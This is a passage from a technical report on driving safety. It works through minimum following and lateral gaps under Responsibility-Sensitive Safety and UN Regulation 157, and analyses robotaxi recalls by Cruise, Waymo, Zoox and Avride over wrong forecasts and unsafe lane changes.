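The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough if $b$ is smaller than $B$. In that case, once the ego vehicle is the faster car, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest at the end.

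RSS also prescribes a response when the gap falls below the minimum. The ego vehicle may accelerate at no more than $a$ for the response time, and must then brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too short. The gap is exactly long enough when the response begins, so the car cannot hit the one ahead, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the longitudinal rule safe and optimal using a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that RSS is a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check, more than a method of driving.

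The proof fails when $B$ is less than $b$. If the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 3 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the ego vehicle in the example needs 5.3 m. The cars are closest 3.5 s after the braking starts, while both are still moving. An engineer who lets a forecaster choose $B$ therefore has to keep $B$ at or above $b$, or use a different formula.

### What a forecaster is trusted with

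A car that keeps 23 m instead of 62 m relies on a forecast that the lead vehicle will not brake harder than 4 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the car does only the minimum the rule requires, it hits the lead vehicle after 2.7 s with a speed difference of 14 m/s (51 km/h). A real car would probably brake harder than the required minimum of 4 m/s². If it braked at 8 m/s² after the same response time, it would stop about 5 m short of the lead vehicle.

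The forecast also has to come early, because the gap must be longer before the hard braking starts. From 23 m, the ego vehicle can reach a distance that is safe under the 8 m/s² assumption in about two seconds, including its response time, but only by braking at 4 m/s² until it is 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) slower than the car ahead. If it slows by only 3 m/s, opening the full 39 m takes 13 seconds, which is longer than the six- or eight-second forecast horizons of the large public benchmarks. A driver who brakes for a child running into the road gives no sign of it two seconds beforehand. Radio messages from cars further ahead can give earlier warning of a queue, but not of a child running into the road.

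Part of the margin can be cut without predicting how other road users will behave. In this example, each 0.1 s off the response time shortens the gap by 4.6 m, so a V2V message that reports braking sooner than a camera can detect it directly reduces the distance needed. The gap is 10 m shorter if the car never accelerates during its response time. If the ego vehicle can reliably brake at 6 m/s², the gap falls from 62 to 32 m. Manufacturers can measure their own car's braking on a test track, which is much easier than establishing how hard another driver will brake.

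The 30 m gap at 25 m/s in this report's earlier examples is long enough under these settings only if the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 4.4 m/s². The control barrier function that Lee and colleagues used is even more permissive. At a closing speed of 10 m/s it allowed a gap of 25 m, whereas RSS requires 87 m for an ego vehicle at 25 m/s and a lead vehicle at 15 m/s.

### Distances across the lane

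RSS has a similar rule for cars side by side. Each car may speed up sideways towards the other during the response time, and must then stop its sideways movement at a minimum rate. For two cars that are not moving apart, the gap between their sides must be at least

$$d_{\text{side}}=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[u_i\rho+\tfrac12 a_s\rho^2+\frac{(u_i+a_s\rho)^2}{2b_s}\right]$$

where $u_i$ is car $i$'s sideways speed towards the other, $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the sideways counterparts of $a$ and $b$, and $\mu$ allows for small wandering within the lane.

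With a response time of 0.5 s, $a_s$ of 0.5 m/s², $b_s$ of 1 m/s² and $\mu$ of 0.1 m, two cars driving straight need 0.29 m between them, or 0.79 m if one drifts towards the other at 0.5 m/s. The side gap is 1.6 m in the 3.5 m lanes of the lane-change examples, so at that speed it becomes too small about when the drifting car's edge reaches the lane marking. At 1 m/s the cars need 1.54 m, so the gap becomes too small almost as soon as the drift begins.

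A situation counts as dangerous only when the gaps along and across the lane are both too short. If one short gap were enough, every overtaking manoeuvre would break the rule. The required response depends on which gap became too short last. A car that closes in on the vehicle ahead has to brake, and two cars already level with each other have to stop moving sideways.

For two cars heading towards each other in one lane, the minimum distance is the sum of both stopping distances. At 25 m/s each, with the same response time and acceleration, they need about 157 m if the car on the correct side brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side to brake harder. Their remaining rules cover right of way, poor visibility and a general duty to avoid any accident that the car can avoid without causing another.

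### The cut-in rule in Regulation 157

RSS is a proposal, but *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has legal force. It governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which an amendment raised to 130 km/h from January 2023. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

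Up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum following time that rises with speed, from 1.0 s at 7 km/h to 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, at 60 km/h. Above that, national rules on following distance apply. The system must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can. If both vehicles are travelling at 60 km/h with a gap of 26.7 m, the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle responds after 0.5 s, the ego vehicle has to brake at only 3.9 m/s² to avoid a collision.

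For cut-ins, the regulation compares the TTC with the closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$, in metres per second. The car must avoid a collision if

$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35$$

at the moment when the front tyre of the other car is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Braking at 6 m/s² removes a closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$ within a distance of $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12$, which takes $v_{\text{rel}}/12$ seconds to cover at that closing speed. The 0.35 s is the time left for the brakes to respond. The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand and the car keeps a constant speed below that of the ego vehicle.

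For example, an ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car in the next lane, travelling at 15 m/s, starts drifting over at 1 m/s. In 3.5 m lanes, the car's tyre travels about 1.1 m before it is 0.3 m past the marking, so the movement is visible for 1.1 s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, which gives a TTC threshold of 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. If the gap is 15 m, the TTC is 1.5 s and the system must avoid the collision. After 0.35 s the gap is 11.5 m, and the ego vehicle has to brake at about 4.3 m/s². If the gap is 10 m, this condition doesn't oblige the system to avoid the collision, but the system must still reduce the risk.

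The condition does not cover a car that crosses at more than about 1.5 m/s, because its movement is visible for less than 0.72 s. It also excludes a car that cuts in and then brakes. If the car in the 15 m example began to brake at 3 m/s² as it crossed the marking, the ego vehicle would have to brake at about 8.4 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road.

The condition does not refer to forecast error. A system passes if it avoids the collision, whether it does so with a neural network, a hand-written rule or very quick braking. The regulation does require some anticipation, including when another vehicle cuts in.

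### The competent and careful driver

An annex to the regulation gives two models of a competent and careful human driver. Under the annex, a collision counts as preventable if the simulated driver could avoid it, though the system may also prevent some collisions that the driver could not.

The first driver only reacts. Perception begins when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, which allows for ordinary wandering. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and the braking then takes 0.6 s to build up to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). In the worked cut-in, the driver starts to brake 1.53 s after the drift began, 0.43 s after the tyre passed the reference line. The driver needs a gap of about 13.7 m at that line to avoid the collision, compared with 11.8 m under the formula. At a gap of 12.5 m, the regulation therefore requires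 the system to avoid a collision that this driver could not.

The second driver anticipates and brakes in proportion to the danger. It first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has gone past. This check is a constant-speed forecast, written into the regulation by hand. If there is a risk, the driver compares the gap with two distances. For two cars at the same speed in one lane, they are

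$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2\times 4}-\frac{v^2}{2\times 7}+2 \qquad d_{\text{unsafe}}=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2\times 6}-\frac{v^2}{2\times 7}$$

where $\tau$ is a reaction time of 0.75 s. Both are the RSS formula without the acceleration term, with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² in the first and maximum braking of 6 m/s² in the second. The other vehicle brakes at up to 7 m/s² in both.

At 25 m/s the distances are 54 and 26 m. With a further 2 m allowance, the simulated driver starts braking at a gap of 56 m and reaches 4 m/s² at 28 m. At 40 m it brakes at about 2.3 m/s². With the settings in the first example, RSS would require at least 4 m/s² from a car that had closed to 40 m behind its lead vehicle. In the worked cut-in, the second driver notices the drift at once and starts to brake before the tyre reaches the marking. It avoids the collision at a gap of 11.8 m even if it never brakes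 harder than 4 m/s². Its reaction time of 0.75 s is similar to the first driver's, so the gain comes almost entirely from the forecast.

### Limits on the system's own lane changes

Under the regulation, a normal lane change by the system must not force a car approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never be shorter than the distance the ego vehicle travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 s after the ego vehicle begins to cross the lane marking, if the system had detected the approaching car for at least one second while the ego vehicle moved sideways before the crossing. Otherwise it assumes 1.4 s.

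For an ego vehicle at 25 m/s and a car approaching from behind at 130 km/h (36 m/s), the gap at the start must be about 50 m in the first case and 61 m in the second. If the sensors detect no car, the system must assume that one is just beyond their rearward range, travelling at the lower of 160 km/h and 30 km/h above the speed limit. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, the sensors need a clear view of about 96 m to the rear before the ego vehicle may change lanes at 25 m/s.

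The limits are looser when the driver has failed to take over and the system has to bring the car to a safe stop. The system may then make an approaching car brake at up to 3.7 m/s², and the minimum gap falls to half a second when the car moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

Some of the lane-change rules require the system to forecast what other traffic will do. It may start a lane change only if it expects the space to stay free throughout the manoeuvre. It must also judge whether a car two lanes over is about to move into the same space, which a fixed distance cannot show. The regulation lists the other car's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic as clues.

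### The 2026 regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a much broader regulation, for systems that do all of the driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the rules become binding at the end of January 2027 as UN Regulation No. 185, except for countries that opt out.

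The forum adopted the same rules in two votes, one for each of two treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part in the first vote, which was unanimous. Under that treaty, a country accepts cars that another member has approved. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, each of those countries then starts its own process for adopting the rules into national law, and may decline with a written explanation.

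Under the new rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulators and other test tools must meet credibility criteria, and the car must record safety-relevant data. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor and report on the system's performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of session reports, records that the drafts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

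The benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver, but there is no fixed model of that driver like those in Regulation 157. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine that standard, and no approach is presumed better than another. A manufacturer could use a simulated reference driver, as Waymo does, or rules of behaviour, which would presumably include distances like those in RSS. Either way, it would have to justify relying on a forecaster to keep a shorter gap, and the approval authority would have to judge that justification without a number to check it against.

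This flexibility suits learned systems, whose failures are hard to list in advance, but the outcome then depends on how rigorously the authority examines the case. The forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agenda for the working group's meeting on 7 to 11 December 2026 includes the assessment of the careful-driver standard and end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor input into a plan.

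### Checking for guaranteed safety before asking a forecaster

A third approach uses a rule to decide when a forecast is needed. It starts from reachability analysis, which calculates every state a vehicle could reach. If the sets of places two cars could reach never overlap, the cars cannot collide. But these sets grow quickly. A car at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s² could be anywhere along a 50 m stretch of road after three seconds, and anywhere along a 123 m stretch after five. On a busy motorway, nearly every pair of cars would fail this check.

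A backward reachable set instead starts from the collision and contains the situations in which the other car, by moving in the worst possible way, could force a collision whatever the ego vehicle did. For two cars in one lane that can both brake immediately at 8 m/s², with the ego vehicle at 25 m/s and the lead vehicle at 15 m/s, the set contains every gap shorter than (25² − 15²)/16 = 25 m. That is far less than the 87 m under RSS because this calculation assumes that the ego vehicle has no response time and brakes twice as hard.

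Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, calculate this set in advance and store it as a table. During driving, the software looks up the two cars' relative position and speed in the table. If they fall outside the set, the situation is safe over the time the table covers, and no forecast can trigger an alarm. If they fall inside it, an LSTM network forecasts whether the other car will keep its lane or change left or right, and then how it will accelerate. The software converts these forecasts into probabilities over a grid of possible positions and adds up the probabilities of the positions where the cars would overlap. If the total exceeds a threshold, the car brakes or swerves.

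The forecaster also tracks its recent accuracy. It concentrates the probability on a few positions when the other car moves as expected and spreads it more widely when the car doesn't. As with adaptive calibration, the spread can widen only after an error has occurred.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on recorded and simulated motorway traffic. Its guarantee helps prevent false alarms, such as when a biased forecast could otherwise make the car brake unnecessarily in a safe cut-in. It does not help with missed alarms, because those occur inside the set, where braking depends only on the forecast. At a gap of 20 m in the example above, a forecast that the lead vehicle will keep its speed can keep the collision probability below the threshold just as that vehicle starts to brake. RSS would require braking there whatever the forecast.

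### Long gaps, disputed numbers and drivers who break the rules

A gap of 62 m at 25 m/s is hard to keep in dense traffic. If every driver kept it, a lane of cars 4.5 m long would carry about 1,360 cars an hour, while a busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000. Other drivers would also move into the gap, and the ego vehicle would have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, and they regard the values in the formula as a compromise between covering more cases and keeping the car usable. Faster responses and better brakes shorten the gap considerably, as the 32 m example showed, though a car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² also gives the driver behind less time. Braking in proportion to the danger, like the second driver in Regulation 157, also partly solves the problem, because the car no longer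 has to brake firmly whenever the gap falls slightly below the minimum.

The values are open to dispute. The lead vehicle's hardest braking is 7 m/s² in one of the regulation's models and 8 m/s² in the example above, which changes the minimum gap by 5.6 m at 25 m/s. Weather can have a larger effect, since a slippery road that halved the braking of both cars in the first example would raise the minimum gap from 62 to 110 m. Under the RSS proposal, regulators would set the values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. Regulation 157 does so for one kind of system on one kind of road, while the 2026 regulation leaves most of the choice to manufacturers. Outsiders can see and contest a fixed value more easily than an assumption inside a trained network.

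The proof also holds only if other drivers keep within its assumptions. A lead vehicle that runs into a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than any brakes allow, and a driver in the next lane can swerve into the ego vehicle. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, and its originators point out that a car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot rule out being hit. They reply that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules, and that the last rule still requires the car to avoid a collision caused by someone else if it can. This is a reasonable standard for assigning blame but a less useful measure of safety, since passengers can be injured whoever is at fault.

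Fixed distances and learned forecasts can be combined if the forecaster may lengthen the gap but never shorten it below the minimum. If the forecaster misses a slowdown, the car still has its full margin. If it predicts one that does not happen, the car wastes some time and energy. This rule prevents the shorter gaps that make forecasts attractive in dense traffic. Needless braking also remains a risk, since the driver behind may be following at much less than 62 m.

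## Four robotaxi recalls over wrong forecasts and unsafe lane changes

Robotaxi companies in the United States have had to publicly describe some of their cars' wrong forecasts. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, under a federal rule, Part 573. The rule exists so that owners learn about defects and NHTSA can check whether repair campaigns work, according to the text in GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards. A robotaxi company owns all its cars and has often updated their software before it files. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its filing served to inform the public about an update.

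Cruise, Waymo and Zoox each attributed a recall to a wrong forecast. Avride recalled its software over unsafe lane changes and did not mention forecasting. None of the four companies' filings mentions radio messages from other vehicles.

### A bus with a hidden front half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car's sensors detected both sections when the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and shortly afterwards the bus began to slow down.

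Cruise explained in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its software kept predicting that the bus's hidden front section would move forward, and assumed that the rear section would follow. The car therefore braked too late. According to Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, it hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), damaging its own front fender and injuring nobody. Cruise called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable.

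An example with assumed numbers gives an idea of the delay. The car and the bus are both travelling at 8 m/s, 10 m apart, when the bus starts braking at 2 m/s² until it stops. If the car starts braking one second later, it needs only 1.8 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it holds its speed for three seconds because of the forecast and then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the bus with a speed difference of about 5 m/s (19 km/h), close to the speed of the real crash.

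The error could occur only if the car first detected both sections, the rear one then hid the front one completely, and the bus slowed within a few seconds. Cruise had introduced the faulty code in a release on 12 January, 70 days before the crash. It updated all 300 affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and filed the recall on 3 April. A bus with a V2V radio would have broadcast its own speed and braking, so the car would not have needed to predict the hidden section's motion.

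### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and neither Waymo had a passenger.

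Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the pickup's rearmost axle had a large steering angle. The pickup was facing backwards, so this must have been its front axle. The turned wheels would have kept pulling the pickup to one side, so it never lined up behind the tow truck. Waymo wrote that its software may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of such a vehicle, but left the cause field marked "not reported". Its blog post attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

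Waymo has not published the path that its software forecast. The software may have assumed that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck, as a trailer normally does. That would resemble the error by Cruise's software, which predicted that the rear of the bus would follow the front. Alternatively, Waymo's software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it seemed to point. At 10 m/s and an angle of 20 degrees, that would shift it sideways by 3.4 m every second, almost the width of a lane. Either forecast could have shown the lane clearing when the pickup's sideways position was not changing.

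The second collision illustrates how cars in one fleet share their faults. Two cars with the same software are much more likely than two human drivers to misjudge an odd vehicle in the same way, so adding cars to a fleet can increase the number of crashes with a single unusual vehicle. Waymo does not state whether the first collision triggered any warning to its other cars.

Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates between 15 December 2023 and 7 February 2024. It updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January, and on 16 February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. By then its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver, and Waymo described the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles as exceptionally low.

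### A car creeping out of a driveway

An empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how such a collision could happen. If a car edges out of a driveway towards the lane of a robotaxi travelling at more than 40 mph (64 km/h) and then stops, the robotaxi's software may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, and plan a path that leaves too little time to avoid a collision.

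If a robotaxi's software is almost certain that another car will keep moving into its lane, the best plan may be to steer around the place where that car is about to be. If the car stops instead, the robotaxi is heading for the wrong space. Zoox's filing does not describe the planned path. According to a company statement quoted in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025), the robotaxi slowed, steered right and then braked hard.

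The statement describes the other car as "quickly approaching", while the filing refers to cars that creep forward. The car may have done both, but the difference matters for judging the forecast. It is reasonable to predict that a car coming quickly out of a driveway will keep going, but less reasonable to be confident about one that is inching forward.

The speed threshold makes sense because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A robotaxi travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), 45 m from a car that has stopped in its path, can stop in time by braking at 4.4 m/s². If it first follows the wrong forecast for one second, it has 25 m left and must brake at 8 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. At 15 m/s (34 mph), the same delay raises the required braking only from 2.5 to 3.8 m/s². The same wrong forecast may well occur at lower speeds, where the car has time to recover.

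Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. On 10 April it confirmed through simulation and analysis that the condition would occur only above 40 mph, and it resumed driving where the maximum speed was lower. It was testing a software update the next day and released it to all affected cars on 16 and 17 April. The recall on 1 May covered 270 vehicles. NHTSA's own summary of the recall (2025) mentions the inaccurate prediction but omits the 40 mph threshold. It also omits the word "confident", which was a clue that the software's stated probabilities may have been wrong.

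### Lane changes without enough room

Avride's self-driving cars, which have an operator in the driver's seat who can take over, have carried passengers in Dallas through Uber since December 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation into them on 6 May 2026, and the company recalled 223 units on 19 August. Avride reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could make a car veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to a car in the next lane or keeping an adequate safety margin. This could happen with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision.

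Avride wrote that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents when it opened the investigation. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 16 crashes, one of them with an alleged minor injury. It includes 18 report numbers, but three appear to be versions of the same report, which also leaves 16. NHTSA may have added incidents by the time it asked Avride for more information in June, but neither explains the difference.

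Avride gave the cause as "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", and did not attribute the problem to forecasting. The confidence here is in the car's own manoeuvre, whereas in Zoox's filing it was in a forecast of another car. A bad forecast could still have contributed, for example if the software wrongly predicted that neighbouring drivers would make room.

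One of the crashes NHTSA listed suggests that forecasting was not always the difficult part. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Avride's report to the regulator, describes a crash in Dallas in December 2025. An Avride car began to move into the right lane at 7 mph (11 km/h), and its front right hit the rear left side of a heavy truck that was going straight in that lane. A forecast that the truck would continue in its lane would have been correct. The car may have failed to detect the truck, misjudged its speed or length, or planned badly around a good forecast. The report doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

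The recall is also narrower than the investigation, since it addresses only sideways manoeuvres. In videos of the crashes, NHTSA's staff found cars that failed to slow for stopped or slow vehicles ahead, failed to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

Avride fixed those with three updates, released between 5 January and 26 March 2026 and installed on all affected cars by 27 April. They limited the car's sideways manoeuvres, restricted which lanes it could enter and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. The description covers only rules for the planner and doesn't mention a better forecaster. A further update, which adds a collision warning for the operator, had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August, and Avride aimed to finish installing it by the end of the month.

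It is unclear which software versions had the defect. The filing covers all software before the 14 July release. The acknowledgement letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), covers only versions before RC-01-05, the earliest of the three fixes. If the defect was not fully fixed until RC-03-26, as Avride's account implies, cars running the versions in between still had part of it.

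The fix did not end all conflicts during lane changes. In May 2026, an Avride car running version RC-03-27, apparently a later release than the final fix, signalled and began to move left after a traffic light turned green. A car behind it also moved left and tried to overtake. The Avride car braked only after detecting the other car, which also braked and was hit from behind by a box truck, according to another crash report copied by Platform Aeronaut. The Avride car was not in the collision, and the overtaking driver may have been at fault.

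### Zoox's 62 lane crossings

Zoox filed another recall in December 2025, covering 332 vehicles. On 26 August, a Zoox robotaxi had made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a while in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, the company had found 62 cases in which its cars crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. None led to a collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives several causes: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. The last two concern the car's own route and plan. Mislabelling is a perception error, but it can cause a forecasting error. For example, if the software labels a queued car as parked, it will also forecast that the car will stay there, and may steer around it.

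Not every robotaxi recall is evidence about forecasters. A car that crosses a lane line because of its route looks much the same from outside as one that crosses because of a bad forecast, and only the company's internal data can distinguish the two. Other recalls have nothing to do with forecasting, such as the one over motorway construction zones, which Waymo (2026) attributed to prioritising hazards wrongly, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

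Zoox also took longer to fix this error than the one revealed by a single crash, because this one had several causes. It released a partial fix on 7 November and the rest on 19 December, almost four months after the first event.

### Which tests might have found the faults

The faults stayed on the road for a long time before anyone noticed them.

| Company | Oldest software in the recall | First crash | Fix on all affected cars | Filing |
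|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 12 January 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 |
| Waymo | 17 March 2022 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 |
| Zoox | 1 August 2024 | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 |
| Avride | 1 October 2024 | December 2025 | 27 April 2026 | 19 August 2026 |

For Avride, the table gives the earliest crash reports in the investigation. Avride's July warning update came after the fix. The time between the oldest software and the first crash ranges from ten weeks at Cruise to almost 21 months at Waymo.

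None of the companies has published the tests it ran before these crashes. The next table gives a judgement on whether each method in the earlier sections would have exposed the fault beforehand. These judgements are based on the companies' descriptions of the faults and were made with hindsight.

| Fault | Average forecast error | Calibration check | Closed-loop test | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
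| Cruise, bendy bus | No | Only on partly hidden vehicles | Only if the simulator hides the front section | Yes |
| Waymo, towed pickup | No | Unlikely, too few examples | Only if someone wrote the scene | Probably |
| Zoox, driveway | No | Yes, if sorted by situation | Yes | Partly |
| Avride, lane changes | No | Unclear | Yes, if other cars don't yield | Yes |

Average forecast error would not have revealed the problem with Cruise's cars, because they had made millions of forecasts in over a million driverless miles, and a few bad ones before a crash would barely change the average. Avride's crashes may not have been caused by bad forecasts, in which case they could have happened even with a perfect forecasting score.

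A calibration check suits the Zoox fault best. One confident mistake does not prove poor calibration, so the check needs many similar cases. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability to a car edging out of a driveway continuing to move, but is wrong in 10% of such cases. Engineers could collect 30 such forecasts, right or wrong, and flag the software if two or more were wrong. This test would catch the fault about 82% of the time and wrongly flag well-calibrated software about 4% of the time.

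Thirty cases is not many, but the engineers would first have to separate them from the rest. In a score over all forecasts, the driveway cases would barely count among millions of cars that stayed in their lanes. The same sorting might have worked for Cruise, whose cars met bendy buses every day, if someone had thought to separately score the buses whose front section had gone out of view. It probably would not have worked for Waymo, because even a very large set of recordings may not include a pickup being towed backwards with its wheels turned.

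Zoox used its simulator to confirm the speed threshold within two days, so the simulator could evidently reproduce the fault. Before the crash, either nobody had run that scene at that speed or the result had not raised concern. A closed-loop test that varied the robotaxi's speed and when the other car stopped would probably have found the problem.

The Cruise crash is harder to reproduce in simulation. Cruise's simulations after the crash showed that similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, because the crash depended on the exact position of both vehicles, the car's speed and the timing of the bus's braking. If each of these three had to fall within a particular 5% of its range, random simulation would hit the combination about once in 8,000 runs. A search that favours dangerous scenarios, such as the one Jing and colleagues used to create collisions,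 would need far fewer. But many simulators give the forecaster a complete list of the surrounding vehicles, so the front of the bus would never be hidden and the fault could not occur.

The same problem affects Avride in a different form. A planner that changes lanes without yielding will pass a simulated test if the surrounding vehicles always make room, and Sun and colleagues found that simulated vehicles tend to do this.

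A minimum-distance rule would have helped most with the bus. With the settings used earlier for 25 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 11.7 m between two vehicles travelling at 8 m/s. The gap in the example was 10 m, so the rule would already have required the car to brake, whatever the car forecast for the front section of the bus. The rule needs only the position and speed of the part of the bus that the sensors can detect. The towed pickup was also visible in the lane ahead, so a rule applied to its actual outline would probably have slowed the Waymo cars. A rule that first assigns each vehicle to one lane might have put the pickup in the turn lane with its tow truck, and missed it.

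The sideways version of the rule covers Avride's unsafe lane changes. A truck 2.5 m wide and a car 1.9 m wide, centered in adjacent 3.5 m lanes, are 1.3 m apart. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s the rule requires 1.54 m, so it would not allow the car to start such a lane change beside the truck. Engineers can also apply the rule to recorded drives and count how often the car breaks it. Avride combined its incidents with near-miss records and data on operators taking over, but only after NHTSA had asked for information. Counting violations routinely could have revealed the problem earlier.

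A distance rule causes the most trouble at driveways. If the robotaxi assumed that any car nosing out might stop dead in its lane, then at 20 m/s it would have to start braking firmly 68 m away. On a road lined with driveways, it would brake constantly, and unnecessary braking can lead to rear-end crashes. In an earlier recall, Zoox said one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside in April 2024, and a motorcycle ran into it from behind. Another motorcycle hit the back of a Zoox test car four days later.

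### What recall filings leave out

The filings are good evidence that a particular fault existed and led to a crash, because companies have little reason to invent one. They are much weaker evidence about forecasters in general. None of the four states whether the faulty software was a neural network or hand-written code, what data it learned from, or how far ahead it looked. Some of these errors may therefore have come from hand-written rules. Cruise's assumption that the back of a bus follows the front sounds like it could be one. The mention of confidence in Zoox's filing suggests a forecaster that outputs probabilities, but Zoox gives no values for them.

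Test results are missing too. Cruise wrote that it had determined the bus scenario would not recur, and Zoox wrote that its update had passed the company's safety clearance process. Neither company gave the number of simulated runs, the range of situations tested or the threshold for passing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an update corrected the forecaster for all partly hidden vehicles or only for the sequence that caused the crash.

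The largest gap is exposure, meaning how often the cars met the situation in which they could fail. The number of recalled units does not measure this. All four companies reported the defect in 100% of those units because every car ran the same software, but that figure does not show how likely any car was to crash. Mileage is only slightly better, because Cruise's million miles covered its whole driverless history and the faulty code had been in use for 70 days. If each of the 300 cars had met one bendy bus a day during that time, there would have been one crash in 21,000 encounters. The real number of encounters could be much lower, and Cruise did not publish it.

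Cruise included such a figure in an earlier recall report. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. It predicted that an oncoming car in a right-turn lane would turn into its path, so it braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other car went straight and hit its right rear side. Cruise reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) that this had happened once in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind.

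One event in 123,560 turns is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about one in 22,000 and one in five million. That range is wide, but outsiders can still compare it with the number of such turns a fleet makes. The filing also includes enough detail to question the forecast that the oncoming car would turn. The car was doing about 40 mph (18 m/s) in a 25 mph lane. A car with good grip can take a corner with a 12 m radius at roughly 9 m/s, so the driver would have had to brake hard before turning. Cruise considered the forecast reasonable because of the lane the car was in, and the police report found the other driver most at fault.

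According to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, Avride said its incidents per mile had steadily declined, but the company gave no figures. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot check this claim or tell whether any decline came from the updates or from driving more miles on easier roads.

Recall filings are also a selective sample. Forecasting errors leave no public record if the planner recovers or another driver brakes to compensate. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox all described their recalls as voluntary, and Waymo filed only after several conversations with NHTSA. The number of recalls is a poor way to rank companies, because a higher count might reflect worse software, more driving or a greater willingness to report.

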